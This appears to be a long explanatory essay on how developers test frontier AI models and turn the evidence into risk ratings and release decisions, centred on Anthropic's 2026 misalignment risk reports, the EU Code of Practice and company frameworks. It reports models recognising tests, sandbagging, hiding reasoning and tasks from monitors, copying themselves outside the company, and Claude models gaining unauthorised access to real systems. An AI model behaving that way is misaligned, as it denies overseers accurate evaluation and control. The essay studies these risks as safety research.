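AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Thirty million short replies would be only about 23 times the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed in their study of simulated deployment. Long tasks are much harder to test on that scale. If each trial takes an hour, 10,000 copies would need about four months to complete 30 million trials. Someone or something also has to judge every result, which Butler and Finelli noted can take longer than running the software.

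### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running millions of trials. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it usually refuses might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each prompt in a test set, then studies how it rises among the most dangerous prompts.

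Let Q be the probability that a prompt at the boundary of the worst 1 in n gets a harmful answer. The researchers found that −ln Q often shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −ln Q is 10 for the worst 1 in 100 prompts and 7 for the worst 1 in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.7. The table extends the pattern.

| Prompt | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer |
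|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 7 | 0.09% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3.2% |

A developer could learn from 1,000 test prompts that a much larger deployment will probably include prompts that produce the harmful answer several times in every hundred tries, even if none of the test prompts produced it.

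The forecasts were useful but often imprecise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In a broader set of experiments, which used 100 to 1,000 test prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. The method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

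These experiments used models from 2024, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. The test prompts and the "deployment" prompts also came from the same source. The experiments did not test what happens when attackers adapt or when people find new uses for a model.

Another approach is to make a rare failure more common and correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then sample its answers. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence in the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the original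 model would rule out only rates above 0.6%.

That method gives the risk for a particular prompt, so the assessor still has to know which prompts people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model. An estimate of a rare failure rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompts.

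Even a large simulation of real use can miss a catastrophic failure. If the failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for that afterwards, but this would not reveal failures that depend on tools or abilities missing from the old conversations being sampled.

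### How scores rise with more effort

Running more trials doesn't help if every trial uses a weak method. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the shortfall when testers do it badly is an elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw on a test called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts at each.

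A developer that had set its warning threshold at 50% would have reported GPT-4 Turbo as far below the danger level, although the model's weights already contained the ability. The model is old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help from scaffolding. The size of the gap between its scores with and without scaffolding is therefore a poor guide to today's models, but an assessor can't assume that the gap has closed.

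Prompts still make a measurable difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well recent models recognise that a conversation comes from a test. They first used a fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model, then chose the best questions for each model. The tailored questions raised scores by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models improved clearly, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and the researchers could not know in advance which models the fixed questions would suit.

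Extra computing power often helps by allowing more attempts, and small chances of success add up, as they do in attempts to break safeguards. If a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a tester who stops after ten will probably report a clean result, while an attacker with enough computing power for 100 will probably succeed.

If the score is still rising as testers add attempts, time or tools, they have not reached the model's limit. A score that has levelled off is better evidence that they have, but it shows only that more of the same effort does not help. A new method could still raise the score, as Naptime's did. The published result should include the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and whether the model had refusal training, so that readers can compare the testers' effort with that of a plausible attacker. Reports of uplift trials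 should include the same information, because participants who use a model badly make it look less helpful than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to classify each one. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In the model families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model always scored highest.

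Some tests are much easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It mistook only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. One way to check is to read the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of trials designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it does.

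Anthropic has tried to measure the test awareness that models don't write down by examining their internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of the individual turns in the conversations, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were ambiguous. Someone who read only the text would have missed about 85% of the turns with clear signs of awareness. Based on other evidence and an overall rate it considered low, Anthropic believed it still understood the model's behaviour reasonably well.

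The problem has continued in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was not always visible in the model's writing. Anthropic also reported that written signs of this awareness were significantly more common in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Li and colleagues explain that researchers have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to awareness. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it believes that nothing in a simulation can cause real harm. In a test of ability, it might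 deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

A clean result could prove much less if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about ten of 1,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in those situations, far above the 0.3% limit that the rule of three gives for 1,000 trials.

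Li and colleagues treat a model's score under direct questioning as an upper bound on its awareness of being tested. They reason that a model unable to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. If so, a low score would be reassuring. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested, and that the questions draw out its full ability. Tailored questions raised scores, which shows that an apparent upper bound can rise when testers improve their method, as Barnett and Thiergart's argument implies.

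Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of observed sandbagging somewhat less reassuring.

More realistic tests make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues ran simulated deployments in which GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of conversations as tests, almost the same share as in real traffic. Agents are harder to test realistically because they interact with files, programs and websites. The researchers had another AI model imitate the responses of these tools, then asked a judge model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session.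 At first, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to random guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the original code. These results come from OpenAI's internal coding work and may not carry over to rare, high-stakes situations, for which there are few real sessions to copy.

### How far a clean result should change an assessor's mind

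An assessor can combine these doubts into one number, the chance that the test would catch the problem if it existed. Suppose the assessor thinks, before the test, that a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous tendency. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have it. A test that catches the tendency 60% of the time would expose 30 of them. The other 970 would get a clean result, but 20 of those, about 2%, would still have the tendency.

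If the test catches the tendency only 10% of the time, it exposes five models. That leaves 45 among 995 clean results, or about 4.5%, so the test has barely changed the assessor's estimate. In general, if the test never gives a false alarm:

Chance after a clean test = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Here b is the chance before the test and d is the chance that the test would detect the problem.

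A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous cases that the first one missed. If it catches 60% of them, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from about 2% to 0.8%. If it has the same blind spot as the first, the chance stays at about 2%. If a model can recognise ten tests in the same way, they may provide little more evidence than one.

The detection rate, d, is the hardest number to find. Developers can estimate it by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether testers find it. Anthropic did this in the exercise where three of four teams discovered a hidden objective, but that result is consistent with a detection rate from about 19% to 99%. Depending on where d falls in that range, a clean result from another such team would lower a 5% estimate that a model has a hidden problem to between 4.1% and less than 0.1%.

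The starting estimate matters too. An assessor who starts with a 50% chance that the model has a problem would still put the chance at 29% after a clean result from a test with a 60% detection rate. Two assessors can therefore agree about the quality of a test and still disagree about whether the model is safe, so they should publish their starting estimates along with the result.

### When a test becomes too easy

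A clean result is especially convincing when the model fails at something much easier than the dangerous task. If a model can't find a simple flaw in a short program, it is unlikely to be able to break into a power station's computers. But this reasoning no longer applies once models pass the easy test. When nearly every model gets nearly full marks, the test is "saturated", and it can't measure how much further a model's ability extends.

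One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 measured how well an AI agent could run a campaign to influence people's opinions. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people. The test could no longer provide a clean result, but it also couldn't establish that the model would manipulate real people.

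Developers can write harder tests, but these cost more and take longer, so developers usually run fewer trials. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Suppose a developer can run only 20 trials of a task that takes a skilled person weeks. If the model fails all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate an attacker who could try ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety margin can allow for some of this uncertainty, but a saturated test can't show how much of the margin is left.

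### The model tested and the system people use

A clean result applies only to the version tested, which may be an earlier checkpoint or one without safeguards. Anthropic says most results in its report on Mythos 5.1 come from the final version, and it specifies whether each test used Mythos 5.1 or the more restricted Fable 5.1.

Which version of a model testers should use depends on the question. To find out whether the model knows how to make a weapon, they should test a version without refusal training, because a refusal and a lack of knowledge get the same score. To find out whether the public can get that knowledge, they should test the finished product with all its safeguards. Combining clean results from the two tests can mislead a reader, because a safeguard that worked in the public product may be missing from the version that vetted customers receive.

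The written instructions that a company adds to a model can change the model's test results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but its answers improved with the safety instructions that Anthropic gives it on its website, claude.ai. A business that builds a product on the same model with different instructions might not get the same improvement.

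Williams and colleagues found that if their simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They also found that the rate of misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it. Updates to instructions and other settings may explain some of this variation.

Clean results therefore go out of date. In the hospital case, the assessor should record the model version, instructions, tools and safeguards used in every trial, and repeat the trials when any of these change in a way that could affect the doses. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials for each of the five prescribing tools. If the developer updates the model every month and the assessor repeats all the trials each time, that adds up to 1.8 million trials a year.

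## Turning the evidence into a risk rating and a release decision

Few developers could run 1.8 million dosing trials a year, and a model that passed all of them might still help someone attack a power grid. Somebody therefore has to combine incomplete evidence from very different tests and decide whether to release the model. The three main ways to do this are comparing the model's abilities with capability thresholds, writing a safety case, and building a numerical model of the risk.

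### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. It replaces the very hard question of how likely a catastrophe is with the narrower question of what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if automated AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

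A threshold like this is specific enough to test, and it commits the developer to a response before there is a product to sell. But it doesn't give a probability of harm, and the developer treats models just above and just below it differently even though the tests may not be able to tell them apart.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised this one in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that steady progress would not count even if it would have been much slower without AI. The change is defensible because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But under the new wording, AI could do a large share of the research without meeting the condition about pace. thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release will always find reasons for an exception.

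### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the hospital tools, the main claim might be that wrong doses will kill no more than one patient a year across the 40 hospitals. Supporting claims would be that the model rarely gets a dose wrong, that other software blocks most of its errors, and that staff catch most of the rest. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately.

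A safety case can combine evidence that has no common unit, such as test scores, past behaviour and interviews with staff. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described the company's 2025 pilot report as the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control through misalignment.

The main danger in writing a safety case is starting from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A safety case for an AI model could fail in the same way if the company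 has already chosen a launch date.

### Numerical risk models

A numerical model starts from a risk scenario and assigns a probability or quantity to each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimate how these inputs change as AI scores on two cybersecurity tests rise. A computer then draws values from the estimates thousands of times to produce a range of results instead of a single figure.

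The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is simpler, because it asks people for the overall probability directly. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on closed models, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

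Over ten years, those figures mean about a 3% chance of such an epidemic without the AI ability, 14% with it, and 4% with both the ability and the safeguards. The comparison is useful to a government deciding whether to require DNA screening. The 0.3% and 1.5% figures are medians under different assumptions about the world, not the ends of a margin of error. Readers also need to know how widely the experts disagreed, which the medians don't show.

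As in the hospital case, multiplying several uncertain inputs gives a wide range. Its width depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose an estimate of 25 deaths a year comes from multiplying four inputs, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is roughly a factor of nine (3 to the power √4), giving a range of about 3 to 225 deaths. If all four inputs are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the combined factor is 81 and the range is 0.3 to 2,025. Experts who have read the same few studies may well share their errors, so an assessor should not rely on the narrower range without checking that the errors are independent.

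### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how one developer combines such evidence. It most resembles a safety case and gives its ratings in words. The part on misalignment considers the risk that a model will deliberately damage an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

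Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across many kinds of input, and "context-dependent" if it is rare enough that tests might miss it. The argument has eight claims.

| Claim | Main support | What could undermine it |
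|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't hide much from the people overseeing them. | Models do badly in tests of unwritten reasoning and disguised actions. | A model that is good at hiding might hide its ability in these tests. |
| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected catastrophic harm. | In the known cases, models seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task. | A model can do great damage as a side effect of a task. |
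| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. | Earlier models' records, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, a review of the training, and alignment tests | A model might behave well only when it expects a check. |
| 4. Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed causes little expected harm. | Weaker versions of the evidence for claim 3, and the difficulty of carrying out a complex plan | The trigger might never occur in a test. |
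| 5. Anthropic would probably limit the harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. | A model would probably need several attempts, and staff would catch at least one. | One successful attempt might be enough. |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from the misalignment in claim 3. | Some protections might still work. | Nobody has noticed the problem. |
| 7. The list of eight routes to catastrophe is good enough. | Staff looked for other routes. | There could be a ninth. |
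| 8. The risk from misalignment that somebody plants on purpose is low. | It is hard to plant without detection, and few people have a motive. | Somebody might plant a flaw for a small purpose and cause a much larger harm. |

Anthropic breaks down the risk from misalignment that arises by accident and follows one of the eight routes. For each kind of misalignment, the formula is:

Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

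Anthropic does not publish numbers for these terms, so the table uses invented ones to show how the claims fit together. In the table, harm is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Chance of catastrophe if it exists | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Unnoticed and pervasive | 1% | 10% | 60% | 0.06% |
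| Unnoticed and context-dependent | 20% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.02% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.09%** |

### Claims that can fail together

Claim 1 does not appear in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it. A clean record for earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not hide their misbehaviour. The same is true of clean alignment test results and the expectation that staff would catch a model misbehaving. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

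Suppose it is false. In the invented example, the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment might rise from 1% to 10%, and the chance of unnoticed context-dependent misalignment from 20% to 40%. The share of harm that Anthropic fails to prevent might also rise, to 90% for the pervasive kind and 80% for the other two. The total risk would then be 1.1%, about 12 times as high, because one mistake changed five of the nine inputs.

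Suppose three arguments suggest that a model is safe: its predecessors behaved well, it passed its alignment tests, and staff saw no problems in a trial inside the company. Each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose all three arguments rely on the assumption that the model can't hide its behaviour, and there is an 8% chance this assumption is false. If it is false, all three arguments fail. If it is true, each argument has about a 2.2% chance of being wrong for its own reasons, so its overall chance of being wrong is still 10%. The chance that all three are wrong is then just over 8%, or 80 times the 0.1% for independent arguments. Even if the shared assumption had only a 2% chance of being false, all three arguments would fail together about 2% of the time.

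A fourth argument with the same assumption would add little. An assessor would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty, such as a limit on what the model can access, because that evidence would still count if claim 1 were wrong.

Other claims in the report are also connected. Claims 3 and 4 both draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. thezvi points out that the part of claim 5 about models copying themselves out of the company or running secretly inside it cites claim 7 as support. An incomplete list of threats would also weaken the argument that Anthropic would limit the harm.

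Anthropic admits four limits to its argument:

- Models may be better at hiding than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The first and third limits bear directly on the assumption that Anthropic would see misbehaviour if it existed. The second weakens the argument from earlier models, because a larger model may not resemble them.

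### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated this kind of risk several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, for models in use in the summer of 2025.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
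| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

A verbal rating can stay the same even when the assessed risk rises. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen and that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards, but the rating was still "very low". The summary of the June report at first gave the risk as "low", until Anthropic corrected it to match the "very low" in the main text. Because a summary can misstate the rating, readers need the reasoning as well.

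Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic attributed the rise in its risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. In some of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

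A formula from *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows why greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating:

Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

In the invented example, the risk is 0.09% if claim 1 is true and 1.1% if it is false. An assessor who gives claim 1 a 1% chance of being false gets a total risk of 0.10%. If surprising incidents raise that chance to 10%, the estimated total almost doubles to 0.19%, although nobody has found a model that hides its behaviour.

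thezvi gives a simpler reason for the higher rating. Claim 8 by itself puts the risk from deliberately planted misalignment at "low", so the total can't be "very low" even if all the other risks are negligible.

The February and August ratings also cover somewhat different things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. According to thezvi, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating rose despite this narrower definition, so a reader who compares only the ratings could underestimate the change.

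The February argument was also simpler, with four claims. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce a dangerous model, that its alignment tests had found no dangerous goals, that Opus 4.6 could not undermine those tests, and that the model had limited ability to reason in secret or complete long tasks. The last claim has become harder to defend as models have improved. The August version relies more on Anthropic's ability to limit harm, covered separately in claims 5 and 6.

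Besides the misalignment rating, the August report revised a February verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. A rating that is based partly on a safeguard can be wrong from the day it is published if nobody has checked that the safeguard is running.

### What outside critics dispute

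thezvi accepts several of the claims, including that models are probably not yet good at hiding. He rejects claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that has escaped notice is, by definition, something Anthropic failed to detect, so it is unlikely to have limited the harm. He also doubts that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to outside computers, or that little harm would follow if Model 2 did so. He would be inclined to rate the overall risk "medium".

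Reading the argument made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had assumed that Anthropic would present its best arguments and had expected them to be stronger. This is a sensible way to read any safety case, since a weak argument from a well-informed author suggests that the author had no strong one.

Anthropic included some criticism in the report, in a review by its own model, Claude. thezvi notes that Claude also raised the concern that training may have taught models to do well on the alignment tests without making them safer. Publishing such a review is useful, but Claude, like any AI judge, may share the assessed models' blind spots, so its objections deserve more weight than its approval.

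METR (2026) reviewed a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating and had significant problems with analytical rigour. It expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with revisions that the updated review had anticipated. METR objected to the argument for the rating, so the risk could still have been very low, but readers would have had to trust Anthropic's judgment.

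### The EU's rules on acceptable risk

Anthropic's ratings don't come with rules for what the company must do when a risk moves from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, does connect the risk estimate to a decision.

A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It can use numbers, words or a mixture, so "unlikely, with high impact" is allowed. It must also write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the Code's four mandatory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the signatory always has a next warning threshold.

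The company must then apply a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

One of Anthropic's tests illustrates how a margin works. According to thezvi, the test asks models to find the causes of past problems inside the company, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Suppose that weak testing hides 5 points of ability, and that better tools could add 8 points before the next assessment. The company should then act at 72% instead of 85%. If the next model improved on Model 2 by as much as Model 2 improved on Mythos 5, it would score 75.3%, which would set off the warning only if the company had applied the margin.

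Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. If they don't, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further. They can add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market, or withdraw it. They must then repeat the assessment.

The rule is strict, but each company writes its own criteria, so two developers with equally dangerous models could follow their own criteria and reach opposite decisions. The Code requires companies to justify their criteria, so the AI Office can at least challenge their reasoning.

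### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The companies' frameworks show who makes the decision. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2.

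| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | An internal governance body |
| Main thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research, with a separate approach to misalignment |
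| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards, and an assessment of whether they are strong enough | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical" | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |

At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The decision needs their explicit approval if it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

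Marginal risk became more important to Anthropic in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which could have meant pausing. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry standard if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

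Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, although the pressure to release would probably be greatest then.

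OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. As with misuse, many increases in risk that each look small can add up to a large one.

More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

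Anthropic had already replied to the worry about pausing in an April update, which stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is for six weeks, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

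The pause shows that a company can stop without a binding promise to do so. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and they can't tell from the policy what would count as satisfactory progress in January.

A pause on release also leaves some of the risk in place. Most of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe involve the developer's own research and computers, and the company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in customers' use than in its own. Keeping Model 2 inside the company therefore protects the public from misuse but does much less about misalignment. Anthropic now reviews a new model before using it internally, but this review is much shorter than the one before a public release. It also gave Model 2 a limited trial in better-controlled settings first. thezvi suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use,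 since the greatest danger may lie there.

### Whether to put numbers on the risk

Anthropic's reports contain many test scores but no probability of catastrophe. For automated research, the August report explains that the probabilities are hard to assess and that staff do not agree on a figure.

There is good reason to be cautious about numerical risk estimates. A figure such as 0.19% looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it long after they have forgotten the guesses behind it. A company could also adjust one uncertain input until the estimated risk fell below a limit. For the least understood steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack because of a new model, experts may have almost nothing to base a number on.

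Words have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic's report does not strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium". One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance, while another might take it to mean 1 in 100,000.

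Numbers also help people find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may discover that one expects many attackers with little chance of success and the other expects few attackers with a good chance. The first would care more about safeguards that discourage casual attackers, and the second about security against skilled groups. The Forecasting Research Institute was able to compare the benefit of safeguards with the danger from a new ability only because its experts gave numbers for both.

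The case for numbers is stronger, as long as developers give wide ranges and explain their reasons. A developer could define "very low" as less than one chance in 10,000 a year and "low" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, then say which band it thinks most likely and how confident it is. If its experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 1,000, that disagreement is worth publishing too, because the people deciding on release should know that the evidence can't settle the question.

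### Who should set the acceptable level

A developer can estimate a risk better than most outsiders, but that gives it no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. The developer earns money from a release, while a catastrophe could kill people who never use the product. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but the public had no part in setting that test.

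In older industries, public authorities usually set the risk limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one case of serious damage to a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. If 100 reactors were all exactly at that limit, there would be one such accident a century on average. A power company can argue about whether its reactor meets the benchmark, but it can't substitute a looser one.

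Aviation regulators based their limit on catastrophic system failures on past accident rates. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures in an aircraft could each cause a catastrophe, so they divided the limit equally and allowed each failure at most one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

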